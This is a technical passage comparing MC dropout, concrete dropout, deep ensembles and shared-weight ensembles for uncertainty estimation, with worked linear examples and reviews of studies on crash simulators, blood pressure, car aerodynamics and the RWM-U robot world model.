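Dropout raises coverage on noisy inputs from 62% to 81%, but only because it widens the intervals in general, and on clean inputs they are too wide. The extra width depends on the size of the reading, not the noise in it. At a reading of 0, every mask outputs 0, so the dropout variance is 0 and coverage is 66%. At a reading of 2, the stated variance is 2.03, which is more than the mean squared error of 1.69. Adding 0.444 to the variance at every reading would have given 86% coverage on noisy inputs.

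The weight stays at 2 here so that only the spread changes. Training with dropout at this rate would lower the weight to 1.8, because random removal penalises a large weight much as input noise does. The error variance on noisy inputs would fall from 1.25 to 1.10. Dropout can therefore make a predictor slightly more robust even where its spread predicts the error poorly.

### From one weight to a deep network

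*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, describes dropout in the last layer alone as common practice. In that case the calculation carries over exactly. Let the output be a constant plus $\sum_k v_k h_k(x)$, where $h_k(x)$ is the activation of hidden unit $k$ and $v_k$ is its weight. The dropout variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k v_k^2\,h_k(x)^2 .$$

This sum depends on how the network spreads a computation across units. If 100 units each carry a copy of $x$ with a weight of 0.02, the output is still $2x$, but the dropout variance falls from $0.444x^2$ to $0.0044x^2$. The two networks make identical predictions with dropout off, so noisy inputs degrade both equally.

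Input noise changes the spread only by changing the activations. Grain in a photograph may activate many units and raise the spread, while blur may reduce their activations and lower it. The spread of a deep network can therefore change more on degraded inputs than that of the single weight, but the size and even the direction of the change need not correspond to the error.

The choice of activation function also affects the spread far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. When the networks extrapolated, the spread grew with distance from the data for ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a linear function of their input, but remained bounded for tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian processes that the two networks correspond to. The sum above gives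 the same pattern for the last layer, because ReLU activations can grow without limit.

Gaps inside the data are harder to detect. For a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the spread is a sum of convex functions of the input, so it is also convex. A convex function is never larger inside an interval than at the higher of its two ends. The spread therefore cannot peak in a gap between two groups of training examples, however wide the gap.

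Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found much the same in networks with two hidden layers, where the convexity argument no longer strictly holds. They trained the networks on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 except for a gap from −0.5 to 0.5. The noise size was 0.05 or 0.2, and the dropout rate was 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. The intervals of both these models widened in the gap and beyond the edges of the data, while those of MC dropout kept nearly the same width throughout.

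A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The network was trained on 10,000 points, all outside a circle. Its errors inside the circle were large, but its predictions were no more spread out there than elsewhere. Combining dropout networks that started from different random weights gave a profile closer to the Bayesian one, because their predictions differed most where data were scarce. However, this requires training several networks, which removes the advantage of training only once.

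Djupskås and colleagues tested dropout ensembles on small artificial problems with a fixed dropout rate, and they say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. Like Gal and Ghahramani, they used networks with ReLU units, but the spread of their predictions did not clearly grow outside the data as it had in Gal and Ghahramani's test. The two studies' networks differed in size and dropout rate, and Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide forecasts may have gone further from the data.

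### Adding the variance from uncertain inputs

Engineers who know how noisy an input is can add its effect separately. Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, do this for a network that predicts where a proton beam deposits its energy in the body. They draw many plausible inputs $x$, run the network with many masks $m$ on each, and split the variance of the outputs into two parts:

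$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_m(\hat y\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_m[\hat y\mid x]\big).$$

The first part is the dropout variance, averaged over inputs. The second is the variance that comes from the inputs themselves. Running dropout at a single fixed input leaves out this second part. In a test with a slab of bone in water, where the position and thickness of the bone were uncertain, the second part dominated. It was largest where the beam stops and at the boundary between bone and water.

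In the linear example, given a reading $w$, the true input has mean $0.8w$ and variance 0.2. Running the predictor on draws from this distribution gives a mean prediction of $1.6w$, and input uncertainty contributes a variance of $4\times0.2=0.80$. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives 1.05, the error variance of the best possible predictor. The dropout term adds another 0.444 on average, which is unnecessary in this example. The method corrects the slope without retraining, but it requires both the distribution of true inputs and the noise variance.

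Pim and Pryer also report that dropout variance increased when they shifted the mean input two standard deviations from the training mean. In some problems, dropout variance may therefore indicate that an input is unlike the training data, although it does not measure the noise in an input that resembles the training data.

### Does the spread shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. In the linear example, with no strong prior, the Bayesian posterior variance of the slope is about $0.25/N$ after $N$ clean examples. The prediction variance is therefore $0.0025x^2$ after 100 examples and $0.000025x^2$ after 10,000. With a weight of 2 and a dropout rate of 0.1, the dropout variance is $0.444x^2$ in both cases.

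*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) turns this into a general objection. Copying every example in a data set many times and retraining with the same average loss changes neither the best weights nor the dropout rate, so the distribution of predictions stays the same. An agent that relies on this distribution cannot tell whether it has seen the data once or a thousand times. The paper describes the argument as somewhat contrived. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the penalty on the weights shrinks as the number of examples grows, so repeated data would have some effect, although the dropout rate would still be fixed.

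One of Gal and Ghahramani's own experiments illustrates the problem. They trained an agent to move through a simple simulated world and drew a new dropout mask for each action, so that uncertainty would lead it to explore. The agent reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the usual method of taking occasional random actions. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to the agent still sampling random moves.

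Supporters reply that developers should tune the dropout rate to the data. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, note that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on parameters that need this tuning, and *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes the same point about the dropout rate specifically. Each rate tried requires its own training run, which is especially awkward in reinforcement learning, where, as *Which Model to Trust* (2021) points out, the amount of data keeps changing.

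### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, let training choose the rate of each layer. Their objective is

$$-\frac1M\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\omega)+\frac1N\sum_{l}\Big(\frac{a^2(1-p_l)}{2}\lVert W_l\rVert^2-K_l\,\mathcal H(p_l)\Big).$$

The first sum runs over a random batch of $M$ examples out of $N$. Layer $l$ has weights $W_l$, dropout rate $p_l$ and $K_l$ units that dropout can remove, and $a$ sets the scale of the prior. The entropy $\mathcal H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so the entropy term pushes the rate up. Removing units usually worsens the fit, so the first term pushes it down. As $N$ grows, the entropy term matters less and the rates can fall.

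Gradient methods cannot adjust $p$ through masks of exact zeros and ones. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each removal decision with

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac1t\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\Big),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $t$ is small. The program multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde z$. With $p=0.1$ and $t=0.1$, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives practically 0 and a draw of $u=0.95$ gives 0.9994. The decision is still almost all or nothing, but it now changes smoothly with $p$.

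They tested the method on the straight line $y=2x+8$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 training examples, the learned dropout rates in all layers were near 0.5. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4. As the data grew, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. In a second test, a model of a cart balancing a pendulum learned lower rates as the agent gathered data, and the agent earned the same reward as with a hand-picked rate of 0.1.

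Learning the dropout rates lets the spread shrink as data grows, but does not make it respond to noise. In the linear example, leaving aside the penalty on the weight, removing the input with probability $p$ raises the average loss by $8p$, while the entropy term lowers it by $\mathcal H(p)/N$. The best rate after $N$ examples is therefore $1/(1+e^{8N})$, which is about 0.0003 after one example and effectively 0 after ten. The stated variance returns to 0.25, and coverage on noisy inputs returns to 62%. The spread also shrinks too fast, since a variance of about $0.025x^2$ should remain after ten examples. This example has only one weight, which is an extreme case, but the learned rate of the input layer also always fell to essentially zero on the standard regression data sets.

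### Learned rates in a crash simulator

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, reports a favourable result for concrete dropout. Chavare's network predicts how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, given the thickness of the beam's two parts. Chavare trained it on 85 conventional simulations and held out five more. Its 25 dropout layers started at a rate of 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. The highest rates were mostly in the layers that bring in the beam's geometry.

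Chavare measured coverage at one point on the front of the beam, over 101 time steps, using 50 dropout passes. A band of two standard deviations to either side contained the true displacement at every step of all five held-out runs, whereas a calibrated Gaussian band would contain it at about 95% of steps. The band averaged 13.75 mm wide, and the peak displacement was roughly 180 mm. The average prediction error with dropout off was 4.50%.

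The 505 covered time steps come from only five runs, so they provide only about five independent tests. Five successes out of five are compatible, at the 95% level, with a method that covers a whole run only 55% of the time. The width of the band also did not follow the errors closely. The least accurate run had the widest band, but the run with the narrowest band had an above-average error, and the rank correlation between width and error across the five runs is only 0.2.

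The weight of the entropy term was fixed at 0.001 rather than derived from the amount of data, although Chavare describes the method as free of hand-set hyperparameters. This weight influences the learned dropout rates, so some of the tuning has moved from the rates to the weight. Every run used exact thicknesses as inputs, so the experiment does not test degraded inputs.

### Masks in a rollout

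In a rollout, engineers can draw a new dropout mask at every step or keep one mask throughout. Either way, they run $T$ rollouts and measure how far the predicted states spread apart. Gal and colleagues treat each masked set of weights as one sampled function. A rollout with a fixed mask therefore uses one candidate simulator throughout, while a rollout with redrawn masks switches candidates at every step.

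Whether the mask is redrawn at every step or held throughout can change the spread greatly. Each mask shifts the next state a little. These shifts accumulate like independent errors if the mask is redrawn, but can accumulate like a constant bias if it is held. If $L=1$ and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.01, the spread after 100 steps is 0.10 with redrawn masks and 1.00 with a held mask whose shift is constant. A real mask's effect varies with the state, so the shifts under a held mask are not constant. If they have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, the spread is 0.41.

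The right spread depends on the predictor's actual errors. If a robot simulator slightly underestimates friction, it makes nearly the same mistake at every step, and a held mask represents this kind of error better. In the example, redrawn masks would understate a constant bias tenfold, and a held mask would overstate independent errors tenfold. In both cases, random variation in the target requires fresh draws at every step.

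A third procedure averages the $T$ outputs after each step and feeds only the average back. All passes then restart from the same state, so the reported spread in this example stays at 0.01 however long the rollout runs. An engineer who uses this shortcut has to add the accumulated uncertainty separately.

### Using the spread to stop a rollout

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses the spread to decide how long training rollouts should be. Long rollouts waste computation early in training, because the model's predictions for later steps are still poor. The method stops a rollout once the spread reaches a threshold, so rollouts should lengthen as the model improves.

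The main test used about 6 million recorded steps of a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. After a warm-up of 50 training rounds on single steps, Zymla and colleagues set the threshold to the typical spread at the second predicted step. Every training rollout then ran for at least four steps and at most 32. For dropout, they measured the spread with 10 passes and tried three rates:

| Dropout rate | Threshold | Training rollouts |
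|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | mostly the minimum of four steps |
| 0.4 | 0.179 | mostly the minimum of four steps |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | became longer during training |

At the two lower rates, the spread at the fourth step evidently did not fall far enough below its early level. The models trained almost entirely on short rollouts, and their errors rose steeply over 32 steps. This would be expected if the spread at a fixed dropout rate depends more on the rate than on how much the model has learned, though the study did not try learned rates. The rollout length adapted only at 0.8, which removes four out of five units. Even then, accuracy was only marginally better than with dropout and a fixed length of 32 steps.

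Using uncertainty to set the rollout length worked better with a small ensemble of output networks than with dropout. The ensemble matched the accuracy of fixed-length training with 72% fewer rollout steps. Zymla and colleagues then repeated the ensemble's sequence of rollout lengths without measuring uncertainty, and the accuracy was the same to within the variation between runs. For this purpose, the spread of the predictions needs only to fall at a suitable pace during training and does not have to be calibrated.

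### What dropout costs

MC dropout is practical because it needs only one trained network. According to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it requires no change to training if the network already uses dropout, whereas Bayesian networks and ensembles need much more computation to train. Chavare's crash model took about 2.6 hours to train on a free graphics processor, and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks would have needed ten such runs.

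The extra computation comes at prediction time, when the network runs $T$ times. The passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass. The added time is also small compared with the time a conventional simulation takes. Pim and Pryer's network took about 0.027 seconds per input for a dose calculation that took the conventional program 344 seconds.

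If dropout acts only on the last layer, the program can compute all earlier layers once and repeat only the final calculation. In a rollout, this saving is lost after the first step, because each mask has produced a different state and every layer must process each state separately. A rollout of 100 steps with 50 masks takes about 5,000 evaluations of the network instead of 100, which may be too slow for a robot that has to choose each movement within 20 milliseconds.

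## Ensembles of separately trained networks

A deep ensemble combines several networks, usually five or ten, trained separately on the same data. The networks share an architecture, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in a different random order. MC dropout, by contrast, uses one trained network and removes some of its units on each pass. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017.

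If member $k$ of $K$ outputs a mean $\mu_k(x)$ and a variance $s_k^2(x)$, the ensemble's mean and variance are

$$\bar\mu(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(x),\qquad s^2(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k^2(x)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2 .$$

The first part of the variance is the average of the members' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, and the second part is the squared spread, which represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of classifiers averages the members' probabilities. If three of five members give a photograph a 98% probability of showing a cat and the other two give it 10%, the ensemble's probability is 63%.

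### Why members agree on familiar inputs

Training constrains a network's outputs only at inputs like those in the recordings. Elsewhere the outputs depend partly on the random start. To see how, suppose that two instruments measure the $x$ of the linear example, and that both are exact in the recordings, so $x_1=x_2$. Each member predicts $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. Because the two inputs are always equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings the sum $b_1+b_2$ to 2 but leaves the difference $b_1-b_2$ at its random starting value. The trained member outputs

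$$x_1+x_2+\tfrac12\,(b_1-b_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

On the recordings, the last term is zero and all members agree. They disagree whenever the two readings differ. The table gives the results for a large ensemble whose starting weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and for noise with variance 0.25.

| Noise in | Average squared spread | Increase in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| one instrument | 0.125 | 0.25 |
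| both, independent | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| both, identical | 0 | 1.00 |

Independent noise breaks a pattern that held throughout the recordings, so the members disagree. Identical noise harms the predictions more, but the members still agree because the pattern remains intact. The size of the spread is also partly arbitrary, since starting weights with a variance of 4 would quadruple the squared spread without changing the error of the average prediction. Disagreement can therefore rank inputs well and still misstate the size of the error by a large factor.

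Averaging also improves accuracy where the members disagree, because for any target $y$

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y-\mu_k)^2=(y-\bar\mu)^2+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

Noise in one instrument raises the error variance of a typical member by 0.375, but that of the ensemble by only 0.25. The difference, 0.125, is the squared spread.

Training a large network leaves far more undetermined than one difference between two weights. According to *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), a leading explanation for the success of deep ensembles is that separately trained members reach distinct solutions, whereas dropout only varies the weights around a single solution.

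### What disagreement cannot detect

The original linear example has a single input, so least squares has one solution, and all members trained on the same recordings reach the same slope regardless of their random starts. Even if each member had its own 1,000 recordings, the standard deviation of the slopes would be only about 0.016. On noisy readings, the squared spread of the members' predictions would average 0.0003, while the noise adds 1.0 to the error variance. Coverage stays at 62%, and the average prediction is no more accurate than one member's.

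All the members make the same error, $-2u$, in response to the noise $u$. The spread of their predictions cannot reveal an error they all share, whether from a worn instrument, a missing input variable or a network too simple for the task. MC dropout did not detect the noise either, since its coverage was higher because its intervals were generally wider.

The share of error that members have in common also determines whether the spread matches the typical error of the average prediction. Suppose each member's error, ignoring scatter in the target, has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. In a large ensemble, the average prediction has error variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and the squared spread is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The two are equal only if $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=0.9$, the typical error is three times the spread.

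### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large and rigorous comparison of these methods under drift. Besides corrupted photographs, they tested rotated and shifted handwritten digits, newsgroup posts on topics absent from training, and records of online advertisements in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

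They compared a single network, ensembles of ten networks, MC dropout, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight. They also tested dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer, as well as temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by one number, fitted on clean validation data, before converting them to probabilities.

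The table gives the median Brier score and the upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the degraded versions of each data set. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, Brier | ImageNet, ECE | Advertisements, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.164 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.129 | 0.391 |
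| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.109 | 0.373 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.053 | 0.366 |

The ensemble is best in every column. Its advantage evidently did not come from having more weights in total, because doubling the filters in a single network or a dropout network brought no improvement at medium and high corruption. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

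They concluded that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling on the image data. On ImageNet this was true of the ECE but not of the Brier score, on which dropout did worse than even the single network. The general ranking had other exceptions. Variational inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on larger tasks. On the advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the entries were random.

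Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruption, but lost much of its benefit as corruption increased. On the advertisements, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Similarly, the cat-and-dog classifier from the section on noisy inputs is calibrated on clean photographs, so the fitted temperature would be 1 and the classifier would remain overconfident on grainy ones.

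An ensemble can outperform other methods and still be overconfident. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, the ensemble again did best, but its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. This was partly because the unfamiliar bacteria belonged to none of the available classes.

### Blood pressure from optical pulse signals

Later comparisons give a less uniform ranking. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles of five networks with dropout at rates of 4% and 40%. The networks estimated blood pressure from photoplethysmography, an optical measurement of the pulse used in many wearable devices. The training data were ten-second recordings from 1,158 people. The four external test collections had five-second recordings, except PPGBP, whose recordings lasted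 2.1 seconds.

The table shows which method did better for systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual blood pressure readings. The last column compares the best version of each method, including versions with recalibrated intervals, using the Winkler score. This score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside the interval.

| External data | People | Lower error | Better intervals |
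|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 40 | dropout | dropout |
| Sensors | 1,195 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| UCI | 10,793 | ensemble | ensemble |
| PPGBP | 218 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

These systolic results are evenly divided, although Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that ensembles predict more robustly under drift. Ensembles did better on diastolic pressure, where they had the best interval scores on Sensors, UCI and PPGBP. Even the clear differences are less certain than they appear, because the researchers judged them by resampling short segments of signal, not people, and the 3,063 BCG segments come from only 40 people.

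The ensemble's spread increased on unfamiliar data, with the standard deviation between members rising from 4.0 mmHg on the original data to 10.7 on PPGBP. For a single network that output its own variance, the predicted standard deviation rose much less, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg, while the mean absolute error rose from 12.8 to 19.3. A calibrated Gaussian prediction with a standard deviation of 12.6 would have a mean absolute error of only about 10.

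### Air flow around unfamiliar cars

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks for computer-aided engineering (CAE) to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface. They trained on 3,252 cars, all fastbacks, and tested on 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates. They compared one ensemble of five networks against concrete dropout, a method that learns its dropout rates, using 20 passes.

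| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals, fastbacks | 51% | 68% |
| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals, estates | 48% | 67% |
| Coverage on estates after rescaling on fastbacks | 93% | 95% |
| Rank correlation of spread and error, estates | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Chance that an estate has more spread than a fastback | 65% | 88% |
| Chance that a notchback has more spread than a fastback | 45% | 56% |
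| Relative pressure error, estates | 0.244 | 0.280 |

The ensemble recognised estates better than dropout did, and its rescaled intervals kept their coverage better. The two methods ranked errors within a car about equally well, but dropout predicted the pressure on estates more accurately. Neither method reliably distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks, whose shapes are more alike.

The raw intervals are too narrow partly because they include only the spread of the members' predictions, since the networks in this test output no variance of their own. A third method, which replaced the output layer with a Gaussian process and also learned the typical size of the remaining errors, had a raw coverage of 90% on fastbacks. The small number of members also lowers coverage. Even if the errors were Gaussian with exactly the standard deviation that an infinitely large ensemble would report, intervals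 from five members would cover only 85% to 88% of the true values, depending on whether the variance formula divides by five or by four.

Rescaling the spread by a constant factor cannot make it respond more strongly to drift, because its percentage increase stays the same. From fastbacks to estates, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% and its spread by 11%. For dropout, the error rose by 18% and the spread by 3%.

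Engineers often need the total drag on the car, not the pressure at each point. One way to estimate the uncertainty in drag is to add the variances at all the points as if the points were independent. Another is to compute the drag from each member's complete prediction and measure how much the results vary. Switching from the first method to the second changed the standard deviation of the drag by a factor of about 1.1 for dropout and 15 to 22 for the ensemble. The large change for the ensemble would make sense if each member tends to be too high or too low over large parts of the surface, so that its deviations add up instead of cancelling. However, the resulting uncertainties did not reliably identify the cars with large drag errors.

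The ensemble needed five training runs, compared with one for dropout. But the ensemble used five network evaluations per car and dropout used 20, so dropout can require more computation than an ensemble once a predictor is in use.

### When the better method depends on the shift

*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (Doyle, 2025) studies networks that estimate how much a treatment would help an individual. A twin network passes the individual's data through a shared encoder and then through two output branches, which predict the outcome with and without treatment. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted variance and actual error on three artificial data sets.

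| Shift | MC dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Doyle suggests that the five networks learned different functions where the strong shift had left few training examples, but converged to nearly the same solution in the other two cases. Dropout still produced some variation because it removes units whether or not separately trained networks would agree. This explanation fits the linear example, where the ensemble's spread is practically zero but the dropout spread is not. But the three data sets also use different formulas for the outcome, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shift's strength.

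### Cheaper ensembles with shared weights

Because full ensembles multiply the cost of training and storage, some developers let the members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba published in 2020, stores one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Each member thus rescales whole rows and columns of the shared matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4,000,000 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000.

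Zamyatin and colleagues found that these savings remove most of the diversity. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its corrupted version at the highest severity. The last column shows disagreement, calculated as the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero when all members agree.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
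|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| MC dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. In another test, on handwritten digits, its members gave almost identical answers and had almost parallel weight vectors, while the members of a deep ensemble differed from one another in both their answers and their weight vectors. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated, but its expected calibration error of 0.206 means that its confidence and accuracy still differed by about 20 percentage points on average.

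Wen and colleagues had reported stronger results for BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale, since the earlier experiments used larger networks and trained them for much longer. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* that the method matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. One of their tests, on the California data set, excluded extreme values of two input variables from training. The table gives average variances, and mean squared errors calculated from the rounded error figures for the test with these extremes.

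| Method | Stated variance, ordinary test | Stated variance, with extremes | Squared error, with extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.011 | 0.044 | about 0.29 |
| MC dropout | 0.024 | 0.226 | about 0.29 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.013 | 0.111 | about 0.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.417 | about 0.03 |

The spread among members' predictions accounts for nearly all of the deep ensemble's increase in variance. Its squared spread reached 0.386, compared with 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. Strong disagreement helps in recognising unfamiliar inputs, but the deep ensemble's predicted variance was more than ten times its squared error. BatchEnsemble's smaller variance was closer to its error. These averages may depend heavily on a few extreme inputs. On a second data set, about diabetes, withholding extremes hardly changed the errors or the uncertainties.

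*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble from one trained network by randomly changing the weights of a hidden layer, then refitting the following layer by least squares so that its outputs on training examples stay close to the original ones. In the example with two instruments, the refit would restore the sum of the weights to 2 and leave random changes in their difference. Quint notes that, as in that example, the members can still disagree little on an unfamiliar input if it follows the patterns in the data used for the refit. Creating and storing the members takes much less computation and storage than it would for separately trained networks, but each member must still be run separately from the first altered layer onwards.

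### Following an ensemble through a rollout

In a rollout, developers can let each member continue from its own predictions or feed the ensemble's average back to every member. Suppose errors persist unchanged, as in the recursion with $L=1$, and at each step every member makes a shared error of 0.03 plus its own constant error, which has a standard deviation of 0.01 across members.

| Procedure | Error of the average after 100 steps | Spread after 100 steps | Ratio |
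|---|---|---|---|
| Members continue separately | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Members receive the average | 3.0 | 0.01 | 300 |

As with MC dropout, feeding the average prediction back as input keeps the spread at its one-step size. Rolling out each network separately lets the spread accumulate with the error, but it does not correct the factor of 3 present at the first step, because the spread never includes the error the networks share.

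If the members also output variances, random draws can represent the scatter in the target. Blørstad and colleagues sample each member's next value from its predicted distribution and feed that value back into the same member. They repeat this many times and compute the mean and variance over all the paths.

### Disagreement in the Robotic World Model

Singh tested the five-member ensemble in RWM-U. This simulator is the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, the four-legged robot simulator on which he had compared rollout training with teacher forcing. Training subtracts the members' disagreement from the robot controller's reward, which should keep the controller away from states where the simulator is unreliable. For this to work, the members must disagree more where the simulator's errors are larger. The size of the disagreement also affects the strength of the penalty.

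The spread ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps. Errors tend to grow during a rollout, so even a step counter would correlate with them. Singh therefore compared the spread with a step counter and with the size of the model's predicted movement, neither of which needs an ensemble. The spread ranked errors better than the step counter at every horizon from eight steps on. On 70 short stretches of recording, its correlation with the error was 0.28 higher than that of predicted movement size. On whole 400-step trajectories, the planned test of the spread against predicted movement size was inconclusive.

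The spread was far too small. One-standard-deviation intervals, which should ideally contain the true value 68% of the time, contained it 16% of the time at the first step and 4.6% over 100 steps. The standard deviations were too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 over 100 steps.

The released program feeds the ensemble's average back to every member. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Scores that penalise wide intervals also improved, so the gain did not come merely from widening every interval.

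Whether accumulated error is a fair test depends on what the spread is for. Singh reads the earlier method behind RWM-U's penalty as requiring the penalty to cover the model's one-step error from the states the controller visits. A spread that doesn't accumulate could still do this. But a later version of the RWM-U paper also claims that uncertainty propagates effectively over long horizons, and the released rollout does not support that claim. The spread was already too small at the first step, before any error had accumulated.

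### Members that share a trunk

The five members of RWM-U share one recurrent network, the trunk, which processes the history and passes its result to five small output networks. In each member, 89% of the parameters are shared by all five. If the trunk discards information or encodes it wrongly, every member receives the same faulty summary. In the example with two instruments, if the trunk passed on only $x_1+x_2$, the members could never disagree about a difference between the readings.

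Singh therefore also trained complete networks independently. The table shows coverage over 100 steps when each ensemble member continues from its own predictions. His own models made predictions for recordings that were not in their training data.

| Ensemble | Members | Coverage, ideally 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 5 | 33% |
| Singh's models, shared trunk | 5 | 42% |
| Singh's models, fully separate | 3 | 48% |

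Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the small number of members. Even if the errors were Gaussian and the members differed by the right amount on average, a spread estimated from three members would give coverage of only 50% to 58%. Coverage reached 60% in a test with five separate members, but that test had only four independent trajectories.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared trunk, because the five separate networks also have 3.5 times as many parameters and receive the training data in different orders. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

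### Why the learned variance collapsed

Each member of RWM-U also outputs a variance for its own prediction. The developers took its low values as a sign that the robot's surroundings involve little randomness. Singh found another cause in the training loss. The program draws a random value from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the target. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is

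$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

This loss is smallest at $\sigma=0$, however noisy the target is. In the linear example, the best predictor has an expected loss of $0.25+\sigma^2$, so training would push the stated variance from 0.25 towards 0. The likelihood loss from the section on noisy inputs avoids this because it also penalises a variance that is too small for the errors.

Singh confirmed the explanation on artificial data with known noise. With the released loss, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small. With the likelihood loss, which the released code contains but does not use, it averaged 0.98 times the true value. In the released robot model, the members' predicted standard deviations were about 1,800 times smaller than the typical error at one step. The controller's penalty uses only the disagreement between members, not these standard deviations, so this defect does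 not explain why the disagreement is too small.

The fault seems uncommon. Singh inspected 13 public code repositories and found that ten use the same kind of variance output. Only one of those ten offers the faulty loss as an option.

### Rescaling the spread at each horizon

A constant factor would have little effect on the controller, because developers could adjust the penalty weight to compensate. But in RWM-U, the factor needed for correct coverage grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each recording had been the test case.

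On the released model, this brought the coverage of one-standard-deviation intervals to within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. Two-standard-deviation intervals still covered only 84% over 100 steps, instead of 95%, because the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian (very large errors are more common) and rescaling doesn't change their shape.

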